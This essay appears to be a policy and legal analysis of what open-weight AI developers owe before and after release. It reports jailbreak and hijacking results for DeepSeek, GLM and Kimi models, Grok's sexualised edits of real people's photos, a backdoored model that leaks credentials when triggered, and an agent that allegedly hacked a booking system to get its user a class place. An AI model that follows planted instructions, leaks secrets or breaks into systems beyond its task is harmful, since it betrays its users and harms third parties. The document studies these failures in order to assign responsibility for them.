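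### Harmful requests and planted instructions

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. By the end of the month, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tested it with 50 common jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a model's safety training. Fortune (2025) reported that R1 blocked none of them, while other leading models showed at least partial resistance. Fifty prompts is a small sample, but even allowing for chance, R1 would probably have failed on at least 94% of similar prompts.

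That September, CAISI published a broader comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, most of which measured ability. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the most secure DeepSeek model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow planted instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away their users' login details.

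The twelvefold difference doesn't show the underlying rates, which could be 12% and 1% or 60% and 5%. CAISI was also working in a political setting, as the Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Its staff ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so the tests left out any filters on DeepSeek's own service. The American group included gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, so the results don't cleanly compare open models with closed ones.

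Even so, R1-0528's weakness to hijacking looks obvious. Months before its release, CAISI had described hijacking as the latest form of an age-old computer security problem and published advice on how to test for it. The harm is serious, and other developers had shown that they could reduce it. The jailbreak problem had been in the news since January, and it remained in 2026. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that a jailbreak published for DeepSeek's previous model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although the new model refused every direct harmful request.

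Another Chinese company, Z.ai, showed that an open developer could do better with GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded the weights and ran the model in a simulated office, where they planted instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. For each situation, they picked the most effective of 31 public attacks, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. They then used software to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the American closed ones.

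This matters for the question about remedies. An open developer whose next model falls for the same public attacks can't say that only closed developers know how to resist them. (Z.ai published no hijacking results of its own, so outsiders can't tell how much of its success came from deliberate work.)

GLM-5.2 did less well at refusing misuse. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when CAISI used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models. It also refused none of ten tasks that involved building exploits, programs that take advantage of a weakness in other software. The exploit result is harder to call a flaw than the biology result, because nothing in those tasks was overtly malicious and defenders also build exploits to find out how bad a weakness is.

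The stakes were higher with Kimi K3 because it could carry out some cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only that ability, not the model's resistance to hijacking. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the offensive work. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had deliberate weaknesses and nobody defending it, so the testers concluded only that K3 could attack small, poorly defended systems if someone gave it initial access. They first published the assessment on 23 July, four days before Moonshot put the weights online. Moonshot could not have retrained a model of that size in four days, but it could have postponed the release.

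Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, received the harshest assessment, though it came from a competitor, Anthropic. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never succeeded against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Z.ai had promised safeguards against malicious requests and said it would reserve the most sensitive exploit features for vetted partners, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. But it also released the weights, as NIST notes, and a developer can't vet people who run a downloaded copy.

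Such tests usually compare a closed model with its provider's filters on to an open model with no filters. CAISI did this deliberately, to match what the public gets from each. The results are a fair guide for someone choosing a model, but a poorer guide to how carefully each developer trained its model, because part of the gap comes from filters that an open developer cannot attach to the weights.

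Developers of open models have a stronger basic duty to protect against hijacking than to fix weak refusals, because users have reason to leave protection against hijacking in place. Weak refusals still matter because many people use open models through a host that runs them unaltered, and someone without the skill or hardware to retrain a model may still be able to copy a jailbreak from social media.

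### Grok's image edits

Developers of closed models also release systems with obvious flaws. In late December 2025, users of the social network X found that they could reply to a woman's photo and have Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, post an edited version showing her in a bikini or less. xAI ran the image editor on its own servers.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days. From these, it estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The group didn't examine the prompts, so it could not tell how many of the images were edits of real people's photos, or how many of those people had agreed to the edits.

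The flaw would be serious even if the number were much smaller, and it was predictable. In 2024, CISA had named intimate images made without consent as a known misuse of AI. In August 2025, The Verge reported that xAI's video generator had produced topless clips of Taylor Swift even though the reporter had not asked for nudity. A tester could have found the problem in minutes by uploading a photo and entering the same prompts that users later did.

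xAI can't easily argue that people merely misused a tool that worked as designed. A request to build an exploit may come from a defender, but a request to undress a stranger in a public reply shows its purpose on its face. The company also had every control that open developers lack. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, and on 14 January X said that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Journalists soon found gaps in the restriction, but xAI could have put at least that much in place before launch.

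### Is it a flaw that users can remove the safeguards?

Everyone who publishes weights knows that users can remove the safeguards. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model, so developers can only hope to make removal burdensome.

One view is that removable safeguards are an obvious flaw of every open release. The weakness is public knowledge, and a developer can confirm it on its own computers before release. If the model has dangerous abilities, the harm could be serious. The developer could avoid the flaw by offering the model through a hosted service instead. By the same reasoning, a carmaker that fitted brakes any passer-by could disconnect could not excuse itself by showing that they worked when the car left the factory.

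If developers must anticipate that users will remove a model's safeguards, then publishing a dangerous model is careless however well the developer trained it to refuse. The developer could not cite the model's refusal rates in its defence, since it knew that they would not last. But removable safeguards make a release dangerous only if the underlying model can do serious harm. A small translation model, for example, could still only translate without them. This view therefore gives no reason to object to most open releases.

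The opposing view is that removable safeguards are part of what openness means, and that any duty has to accept this. A hospital that teaches a model its own terminology and a criminal who removes its refusals both rely on the freedom to retrain it, and a developer can't withhold that freedom from the criminal while leaving it with the hospital. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists other benefits of openness: users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own tasks and rely on a version that no provider can change or withdraw. On this view, treating removability as a flaw to be fixed with a hosted service would mean giving up open release.

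The duty would be meaningless if a developer could meet it by training its model to refuse, publishing impressive test results and disclaiming whatever happened once somebody removed the refusals. Those tests would cover a version of the model that no serious attacker is going to use. CAISI acknowledges this limit in its work on GLM-5.2, where it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it measured only what they could do with prompts.

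American courts once divided over a similar question about cars. In *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), a federal appeals court held that a carmaker did not have to design for collisions, even foreseeable ones, because they are not part of a car's intended purpose. Two years later, another appeals court disagreed in *Larsen v. General Motors*. It reasoned that crashes are a predictable part of driving, so a maker must take reasonable care that its design does not make the injuries worse. *Larsen*'s approach prevailed. Under it, a car is not defective merely because it can crash, but it may be if its steering column impales the driver in a crash.

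The parallel is imperfect, since few drivers crash on purpose, while people remove safeguards deliberately. Still, developers of open models should expect users to remove the safeguards, as carmakers expect crashes, and ask what the model could do without them. If it could help a novice make a biological weapon, that ability is the flaw, and the developer must remove it or keep the weights private. If the model could do little harm, the developer can publish the weights.

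Both views lead to the same result for the biological weapon and the translation model. They differ over models like Kimi K3, which without safeguards may help attackers and defenders alike. If removability counts as a flaw, the developer is presumed at fault and has to justify publishing, but if it is a given, the critic has to show that publishing this particular model was unreasonable. The second approach suits negligence law, which already puts the burden of proof on the claimant. It also fits the purpose of the test better. Courts can distinguish careful open developers from careless ones by whether they examined their models without the safeguards, but not by removability, which all open models share.

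For the same reason, a closed developer that sells fine-tuning must consider what customers could do with its model if they trained away its refusals.

### Hindsight and the passage of time

Almost any flaw looks obvious after it has hurt someone. Kamin and Rachlinski demonstrated this in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), an experiment in which people judged whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About three quarters of those who decided in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those who learned that a flood had happened thought the city negligent for not taking the precaution.

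In AI the effect could be large because a model can go wrong in so many ways. Suppose a developer lists 200 conceivable flaws before release, all about equally likely, and testing for each would cost $50,000. One of them later causes a disaster. The developer had no reason beforehand to single out that flaw, so the fair question is whether it should have spent $10 million testing for all 200. In hindsight, though, it seems absurd that the developer did not spend $50,000 to prevent the disaster.

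The best way to avoid judging in hindsight is to answer the four questions from documents that existed on the day of release. Since 2023, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit, has published a list of the main security risks in applications built on language models, with planted and malicious instructions at the top. A developer that ignored the first item on that list can't claim it is being judged in hindsight. A developer does have a good defence if its model failed in a way that no list, paper or incident report had mentioned.

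Later repairs can mislead too. xAI's restrictions of January 2026 make its failure to impose them in December look careless. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, American courts don't accept such repairs as proof of negligence, partly because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. A claimant can still use them to show that a precaution was feasible, if the company denies that it was. This is a good rule for regulators as well. The restrictions show that xAI had a remedy, but the warnings of 2024 and 2025 are the evidence that it should have seen the problem coming.

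More flaws also become obvious over time. Hijacking through planted instructions was a research finding in early 2023, when Greshake and colleagues described it in *Not What You've Signed Up For*. By early 2025 a government office was publishing advice on how to test for it, and by mid-2026 an open-weight model could withstand all the public attacks that CAISI tried. A developer that released a vulnerable agent in 2023 could reasonably say that nobody yet knew what to do. But developers have to meet the standard that applies when they release each new model, so DeepSeek could not excuse a flaw in 2026 on the grounds that it had been excusable in its earlier models.

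Weak refusals can become more harmful as a model gets better at writing exploits, even if the refusals themselves don't change. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, which tests how well models build exploits against the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, released two months later, according to eWeek. The two figures come from different testers and may not be strictly comparable, but the upward direction is clear enough.

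## How losing control after release changes the duty

A closed provider that learns of a flaw after release can correct the model for everyone, but an open developer can only publish a better version and ask people to switch. Some people conclude from this that an open developer should owe less than a closed one, and others that it should owe more.

### The argument for a lighter duty

The argument runs as follows:

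- Nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do.
- After release, an open developer cannot monitor how people use its model, recall the copies or force anyone to update.
- So an open developer has no duty to do these things.

Legislators don't always account for developers' loss of control after release. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Untangling AI Openness*, give the example of SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers of the most capable models to meet monitoring and other obligations after release, which developers of open-weight models could not have done.

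But the argument covers only what happens after release, not what the developer could have done beforehand. It shows that open developers owe less care overall only if nothing replaces the missing duties, and critics of open release deny this.

### The reply

The critics start earlier, when the developer still holds every copy of the model:

- The developer chose to publish the weights.
- It knew that it could not take them back.
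- Anyone who knowingly gives up the chance to correct a mistake later must take more care not to make it.
- So an open developer owes more care before release than a closed one.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of how governments and developers handle open-weight models, proposes that developers open a model only as far as they have shown it to be safe, because nobody can recall a released model and users can get around its safeguards. Engineers already think this way about machines they can't repair, which is why they test a satellite more thoroughly than a delivery van.

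Both sides accept that an open developer can't recall its model, but they disagree about whether this excuses the developer, since it chose to give up control. Critics of open release can compare the developer to a man who gambles away borrowed money and still owes it even though he can't repay it. Defenders can answer that the borrower had a duty to repay before he gambled, whereas the developer never had a duty to watch over its users forever. A chemist who publishes a textbook can't recall the copies either, and hardly anyone thinks she did wrong by selling them.

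The defenders are right that giving up control is not wrong in itself. But if an author had worked out a simple recipe for nerve gas, being unable to recall the book would be an excellent reason not to print it. How much extra care an open developer owes depends on how much harm the model could do and how much of that harm a later correction would have prevented.

To apply Hand's formula to invented figures, suppose a new model has a 50% chance of containing a hijacking flaw that would cost other people $50,000 a month. A $150,000 test would find the flaw before release, and the developer could then fix it cheaply.

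- A closed provider that skips the test notices the flaw after two months and corrects it for everyone. The loss is $100,000 if the flaw exists, so the expected loss is $50,000. The provider doesn't owe the test.
- An open developer that skips the test also notices after two months, and publishes a corrected version. But half of the use stays on the old file for another 20 months, which adds $500,000. The expected loss is $300,000, so the developer owes the test.

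The difference shrinks if people update. With these figures, the open developer has a duty to run the test only if more than a fifth of use stays on the old file. The closed provider still has to pay for the monitoring needed to notice the flaw and for correcting it.

An open developer cannot recall its model or force updates after release, so it has no duty to do either, but it owes no less care before release. If the danger is grave, the inability to recall the model is a reason to keep the weights private.

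### Responsibility follows control

Dries Buytaert (2026), in *Responsibility follows control*, proposes a principle for dividing the work among everyone involved. Buytaert founded Drupal, an open-source system for running websites, and he describes himself as firmly in the open-weights camp. He thinks the debate treats the decision to release a model as the only one that counts, although people further down the chain make choices that also determine whether anyone gets hurt. Each of them should answer for the choices they control:

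- Developers answer for training, testing, documentation and the decision to release.
- Hosts that distribute the files answer for checking them, for showing where a model came from and for any limits on access.
- Product builders answer for which data and tools the model can reach, which actions need a person's approval and what the system logs.
- Users answer for deliberate misuse.

Anyone can copy the code of Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, and if a site owner uses it to run a fraudulent website, the site owner is responsible. But the project controls how it handles security flaws. When someone privately reports one, Drupal's security team keeps it confidential while preparing a fix, then publishes the fix with an advisory telling site owners to upgrade. The team can't force owners to upgrade, but it gives everyone who wants protection a fair chance to get it.

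An open AI developer could address hijacking by releasing a fixed version of the model with a security advisory. This would not work for misuse, because an attacker will keep the old copy, and an advisory about that version's weak refusals may only help him identify which version to look for.

*Responsibility follows control* could also be a dangerous slogan. If courts looked only at who had control when the harm occurred, a developer could shed its responsibility by publishing the weights. Buytaert avoids this by counting the release itself as a choice the developer controls.

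A case from Australia shows how Buytaert's division of responsibility might work. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), a man asked his AI agent to get him a place in a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly broke into the booking software and pushed someone else out. Under Buytaert's principle, much of the responsibility would fall on whoever built the agent and let it act without approval. The user would bear little if he had no idea that it might break in. The model's developer would also be responsible if ordinary testing would have shown that the model hacks into systems without being asked. None of this depends on whether the weights are public, although with an open model there are usually more companies that could be responsible.

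Buytaert would let a government block a release only in exceptional cases, when it has clear evidence that the answer to both of these questions is yes:

- Would the release make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools that people can already use?
- Would blocking it meaningfully reduce the danger, or would people simply get the model from another country or by another route?

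He defines catastrophic harm as mass casualties or something comparable, which excludes ordinary fraud and product failures. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached this threshold, but he thought one eventually would. He calls irreversibility the strongest argument for restricting open releases, because publication could be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control.

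Comparing a release with what people can already do measures its marginal risk, the risk that the release adds. The comparison is fair to each developer, but it can miss risk that builds up gradually. If ten models each make an attack slightly easier than the last, each may pass, even though together they have made the attack much easier. Asking what blocking a release would achieve has a similar gap. When two companies are about to publish equally dangerous models, blocking either one alone would achieve little, so each can cite the other's model as a reason not to block its own.

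His test also works only if somebody examined the model before release, since otherwise the government will have no clear evidence either way. And it limits governments but doesn't settle what a developer owes. A developer could be careless in publishing a model that is ideal for fraud, even if no government had grounds to stop it.

### Dividing the work along the chain

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and campaign groups, drew up a more detailed division of responsibilities after a workshop with GitHub in April 2024. Its *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* lists 15 tasks and the main actors for each. Developers are among the main actors for 12 of them. The other three are moderating the models on a hosting site, adding safeguards for a particular use, and taking action against people who break the rules.

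Buytaert looks for the person who controls each decision, while Partnership on AI often gives several actors a part in preventing the same harm. To prevent intimate images made without consent, for example, developers can screen their training data, and companies that fine-tune the model can add filters. Hosting sites can act against models tailored to making such images, app builders can let users report abuse, and social networks can limit the images' spread. If one of these actors fails, the others still provide some protection. But each may also assume that another has dealt with the problem, and Partnership on AI warns that no one may end up taking responsibility.

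After release, the developer should still watch public forums and social media for signs of misuse and give people a way to report problems. But it can't shut down systems that others have built on its weights. The list includes this limit, along with a suggestion that supports the critics' reply: developers should hold open models to a higher bar when evaluating the risk of abuse, because fewer remedies remain after release.

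A host that runs an open model on its own machines can monitor use much as a closed provider does. A site that only distributes the model can't see what happens on other people's computers, but it can remove a model that someone has modified to do harm, or make it harder to find.

Microsoft and Nvidia published joint guidance in October 2026 that focuses on businesses that adopt open models. According to Markovic (2026), in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the two companies cover 30 types of risk and warn that businesses running open-weight models on their own machines may have to supply controls a closed provider would otherwise handle. Scovetta (2026) announced the guidance in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* as a way for businesses to manage these risks with shared categories, evaluations and controls.

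The guidance advises companies to find out where a model came from before testing its behavior. Somebody may have altered the file on its way from the developer, and fine-tuning or compressing a model can weaken its protections without reducing its performance. A cryptographic signature, a digital seal that only the developer can produce, lets a company confirm that it has the file the developer published. Testing can't confirm this, because an altered model may behave normally in every test. If there is no signature, the company should record the file's integrity as an open risk.

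Nvidia publishes open models, so it benefits when customers do the checking. The advice is still sensible, because only the adopting company knows which data and tools it will connect to the model. But the developer must first sign the file and disclose known weaknesses, or the company can't verify the signature or guard against those weaknesses.

### When nobody downstream can take over

A developer's duty can pass to someone downstream only if they are able and willing to take it on. In *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, Maor (2026) warns that many companies drawn to open models by lower costs, privacy and greater control are not addressing the risks that come with these benefits.

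Others want to check a model but can't. The security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that stays dormant until a secret trigger appears, in a small open model. This took only an open base model, a public dataset and a rented chip. When the researchers ran the model through OpenAI's coding tool Codex, it handed over a project's login credentials as soon as the trigger appeared. Markovic reports that they wrote that "almost nothing you run today would notice". According to Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026), some of the risks in the October guidance had no public test, and Scale, which sells further training for open models, built its own tests.

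A dental practice can reasonably confirm a signature and read the documentation, but a developer shouldn't count on it to find a hidden flaw. Nobel and colleagues consider giving users a "duty to inquire" that grows with the risk of their planned use, but they point out that users may be unable to fulfil it if the developer has kept other parts of the system, such as the training data, closed. The duty to find such flaws therefore stays with the developer, or with a company further down the chain that has the skills to find them and charges for that work.

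There is no point in shifting a precaution from the developer to a malicious user. Criminal law already forbids him to attack a hospital's network, and he plans to do it anyway. Making users responsible for deliberate misuse settles who deserves the blame, but only someone earlier in the supply chain can prevent the attack.

Victims can't sue an anonymous user they can't find, so they will look for a defendant they can identify, probably the developer or a host. It would be unfair to make a careful developer pay because the attacker can't be found, and equally odd to excuse a careless one for that reason. Under negligence law, the attacker's disappearance has no bearing on whether the developer was careless. If it was, American states differ on whether it must pay for the whole harm or only for its own share.

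Nobel and colleagues also discuss making hosts liable for misuse they could have foreseen and prevented. This would put pressure on somebody the courts can reach, but they warn that it could discourage companies from providing essential services. Buytaert makes a comparison with bars, which in many American states are liable if they serve a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone. A host that runs a model can see suspicious requests, much as a bartender can see the customer. A developer can't see what people do with its model on their own machines, so a court could fault it only for what it should have expected of the public in general.

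### Misuse and modification in court

In law, an intervening cause is someone else's act that comes between a defendant's carelessness and the harm. It can break the chain of causation, so that the defendant is no longer liable. An open developer can argue that the attacker who misused its model, or the stranger who removed its safeguards, broke that chain.

Foreseeable misuse by someone else often doesn't end a defendant's liability. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a summary of American case law that judges often follow, applies this rule when the defendant's conduct is careless because of what a third person might do. If the third person then does it, that act does not excuse the defendant, even if it is a crime. A locksmith who carelessly gives a stranger the key to someone's house can be liable for the resulting burglary, along with the burglar.

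Courts are less willing to impose liability for harm done by a third party when the danger is ordinary. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), the California Supreme Court held that a woman who had left her key in her car owed no duty to a person injured by the thief's bad driving. Ten years later, in *Hergenrether v. East*, the same court upheld liability when workers had left a two-ton truck overnight with the key inside. Theft was more likely in that neighbourhood, and a heavy truck could do more damage if driven by someone who didn't know how to handle it. By analogy, a developer that publishes an ordinary chatbot has a much stronger case against liability than one that publishes a model able to break into company networks.

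A separate problem is that customers can modify a product after its release. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a worker had injured his hand in a plastic-moulding machine after his employer cut a hole in its safety gate. New York's highest court ruled for the manufacturer, reasoning that it did not have to design a machine that was impossible to abuse or whose safety features were impossible to bypass. But in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which concerned a meat grinder without its guard, the same court held that a manufacturer may still be liable for failing to warn about the danger when a customer has removed a guard. Courts in some other states are more willing to hold manufacturers liable for foreseeable modifications.

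A claimant whose only complaint is that users could remove a model's refusals would probably lose under *Robinson*. *Liriano* wouldn't help much against deliberate misuse, because the person who removed the refusals wanted the model to be dangerous. The claimant would do better to argue that the developer should never have published a model with such a dangerous ability, because the foreseeable misuse is then what made the release careless.

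What the modification did also matters. If a stranger removes the refusals from a model that can already explain how to build a weapon, the dangerous ability came from the developer. If he instead trains a translation model on weapons research he collected, he supplied the ability, and the developer has a strong argument that the stranger's act broke the chain of causation. Many real cases will be mixed, and a court would need to compare the model before and after the change. With open weights, at least, an expert can download the original and test it.

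### "As is" licences

Most open models come with a licence that disclaims responsibility. Moonshot based Kimi K3's licence on the MIT licence, which provides software "as is", without warranty of any kind. The disclaimer matters most to companies that adopt the model, because they may have no claim against the developer if a flaw costs them money. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide for such companies by the law firm Cooley, warns that a developer also might not offer an indemnity (a promise to cover the customer's losses), which hosted services often provide.

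The licence's disclaimer is much weaker against people who never agreed to it, such as a hospital after an attacker used the model to shut down its network. Publishing software also does not exempt a developer from tort law. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that tort liability applies unless a statute removes it, and that no American statute protects software as such.

Some developers forbid harmful uses in their licences. Honest users can see from these terms what the developer considers unacceptable, but NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, noted in 2024 that such terms can be hard to enforce. Partnership on AI points out that usually only the rights holder can sue. The rights holder would first have to find the person who broke the terms. A developer therefore can't treat a ban on cyberattacks in its licence as a precaution against them.

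### The most irreversible release may carry the least legal risk

Nobel and colleagues conclude that, taken together, these defences may mean that the kind of release that is hardest to undo will "carry the least legal risk". A developer that publishes powerful weights without safeguards can cite its licence and argue that someone else's misuse caused the harm. It can also say that permanent safeguards are impossible in a model anyone can modify. If the loss is purely financial, the victim may have no claim. Once copies have spread, nobody may be able to trace the harm to any one actor.

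A company that publishes its safety evaluations, system prompts and operating logs gives claimants evidence they can use against it, while one that publishes only the model weights does not. Developers therefore have a reason to release the weights, which are the dangerous part, and withhold the information that would help others use them safely.

The developer's legal defences are not equally strong. The licence doesn't bind people who never agreed to it. The defence that permanent safeguards are impossible fails if the claimant objects to the decision to publish, because the developer could have kept the weights private. The difficulty of tracing an attack to a particular model is a stronger defence, because changing the standard of care won't help a victim who can't show which model the attacker used.

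Nobel and colleagues suggest penalising the reckless distribution of high-risk components, perhaps by narrowing the defences available when somebody suffers physical or emotional harm. They also suggest protecting developers that disclose what auditors need, and warn that broader liability could crush small community projects. A more modest change would help with the basic duty. Courts could refuse to accept loss of control as a defence in itself and ask whether the developer took reasonable care before release, which would leave careful open developers no worse off.

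### Which duties persist, lapse and move

The table compares an open developer with a closed provider that runs its own model and product. A duty persists if the open developer can still perform it, lapses if nobody can, and moves to whoever downstream now controls the relevant choice.

| Duty | After open release | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model before release, including without its safeguards | Persists | Developer |
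| Decide whether the weights are safe to publish | Persists | Developer |
| Publish a safe file and sign it | Persists | Developer |
| Disclose known flaws and explain how to guard against them | Persists | Developer |
| Accept reports, warn users and offer corrected versions where practical | Persists | Developer |
| Recall every copy | Lapses | Nobody |
| Force every user to update | Lapses | Nobody |
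| Monitor copies that people run privately | Lapses | Nobody |
| Log requests and block abusive accounts | Moves | Hosts that run the model |
| Check that the file is the one the developer published | Moves | Distributors and adopting companies |
| Limit the model's access to data and tools, and require approval for risky actions | Moves | Product builders |
| Test a modified version | Moves | Whoever modified it |

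## What an open developer can still do before release

After release, an open model has only the protection that its developer built into the weights or published alongside them. Some of these precautions are cheap and reliable, while others have worked only in experiments on small models. This difference matters because developers cannot have a legal duty to take precautions that no one yet knows how to take.

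### Safe files, signatures and records of origin

The easiest precaution is to save the weights in a format that can't carry program code, such as safetensors. The Hugging Face page for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 lists the model's weights in that format. A safe format protects the computer that opens the file, but it doesn't help detect a backdoor trained into the weights. Some models also come with separate program files, which can still contain malicious code.

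To sign a model, the developer runs each file through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters. Changing a single number in the file produces a different string. The developer signs the strings with a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone who downloads the model can compute the strings again and use the public key to confirm that the developer signed them.

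The signing software is free, so the main burden is guarding the secret key, which a thief could use to sign a poisoned file. A signature protects only people who check it. It also covers only the exact file the developer published, so anyone who fine-tunes the model needs to sign the new version.

A record of origin can simply list the models and data a developer built on. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the American startup Thinking Machines trained its open-weight model Inkling partly on data generated by other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A company adopting Inkling would want to know this, because a model can pick up faults from the models that generated its training data.

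Making a record that survives modification is much harder. A developer can build a watermark, a hidden identifying pattern, into the weights so that investigators could recognise the model even after someone altered and renamed it. This would help victims who can't prove which model an attacker used. But Casper and colleagues report that current watermarks can become undetectable after ordinary changes such as fine-tuning or compression. Researchers are also working on cryptographic proofs that a developer trained a model as claimed, for example without certain data, but these would take too much computing to be practical for large models.

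### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Models acquire most of their knowledge during pretraining, the first phase of training, in which they learn from a large collection of text. If the developer removes dangerous material from that collection, the model will have little dangerous knowledge to give an attacker who disables its refusals.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards. Their filter first searched every document for terms typical of sensitive biology papers. About 92% of the documents passed this stage. A small AI classifier could then judge the rest, but the strictest version of the filter discarded them without this step. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

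The researchers trained one model on all the text and others on filtered text. They then asked the models questions about biology that is harmless but close to what a weapon maker would need to know. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. When the filtered models had to rate each answer separately, they did no better than chance. In other subjects, the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one.

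Next, the researchers tried to add the missing knowledge by training the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant biology text. The models remained substantially resistant throughout, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid safeguards that the researchers had added to other models after pretraining.

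This resistance has limits. The attack took less than a day on two chips, so the computing power required won't stop a determined attacker. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether the difficulty of getting suitable training text would hold attackers back much.

A filtered model can also use dangerous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well on them after reading the relevant abstracts. A model with a search engine might therefore find much of what the filter removed. The researchers reply that a person with a search engine could find the same papers without the model. But human experts search their own field better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues suspect the same is true of models. If so, filtering would still make a model a worse research assistant for an attacker,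 but they know of no direct test on large models.

Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics, stopped the models from using the abstracts. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss seems to count against filtering training data. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI filtered out hazardous biology and roughly halved the text it used from several biology datasets. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut this way. After training both models to stop refusing, they found little difference in biological skill.

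The two results may not conflict. A student can still learn a subject from half the papers on it, but O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all of them. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of the filtering may matter a great deal, and add that comparison is difficult because developers often don't publish how much they removed.

On the evidence so far, filtering training data works best for whole scientific fields and poorly for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. It is unclear whether filtering would work for cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. A developer that removed everything about software vulnerabilities might produce a model that couldn't fix them. So the best-tested filters would do little to prevent cyberattacks, the main danger of models like Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

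Developers also have to filter the data before training, so they may discover a mistake in the filter only at the end of training, when correcting it could mean starting again. A startup that fine-tunes somebody else's base model can't filter that model's pretraining data, but it can choose a base model whose developer did.

### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Filtering denies the knowledge to everyone, including vaccine researchers. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a way around this. Their team came from AE Studio, a technology company, and Anthropic, and their method, GRAM, works as follows:

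1. Before training, the developer adds a small module to each layer of the model for every sensitive field, such as virology.
2. When the model trains on virology text, the training always adjusts the virology modules. It adjusts the shared core only some of the time, so that specialised knowledge collects in the modules.
3. When the model trains on ordinary text, the training adjusts the core. Now and then it also switches on a module at random, so that the core learns to work with or without it.
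4. Before publishing the weights, the developer deletes the virology modules.

The researchers tried this on a model with 800 million parameters and four fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Deleting a field's modules removed about as much knowledge of that field as filtering the training data would have, with almost no loss elsewhere. The knowledge was also about as hard to restore with a little fine-tuning as it was in a filtered model. A model trained on all the data and then put through "unlearning", a procedure meant to erase knowledge after training, recovered most of it.

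That attack was weak, using about half a million tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as many. Roland and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that a stronger attacker would recover part of the knowledge.

GRAM did better than filtering when half the training text had no labels to show which field it belonged to. After filtering, the model was as skilled in the fields the researchers wanted to remove as an ordinary model given 85% of the usual training. With GRAM, the figure was 60%. The researchers think that once a module has begun to specialise, it also absorbs what the model learns from similar unlabelled text. This could be an advantage, since nobody can label trillions of words perfectly.

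GRAM can also save money. Producing five versions of a model by filtering the training data takes five training runs, while GRAM takes one. That helps a company that wants to keep the full model for vetted scientists and publish a reduced one. A developer that wants only a single public version saves nothing, because it could filter the data and train once.

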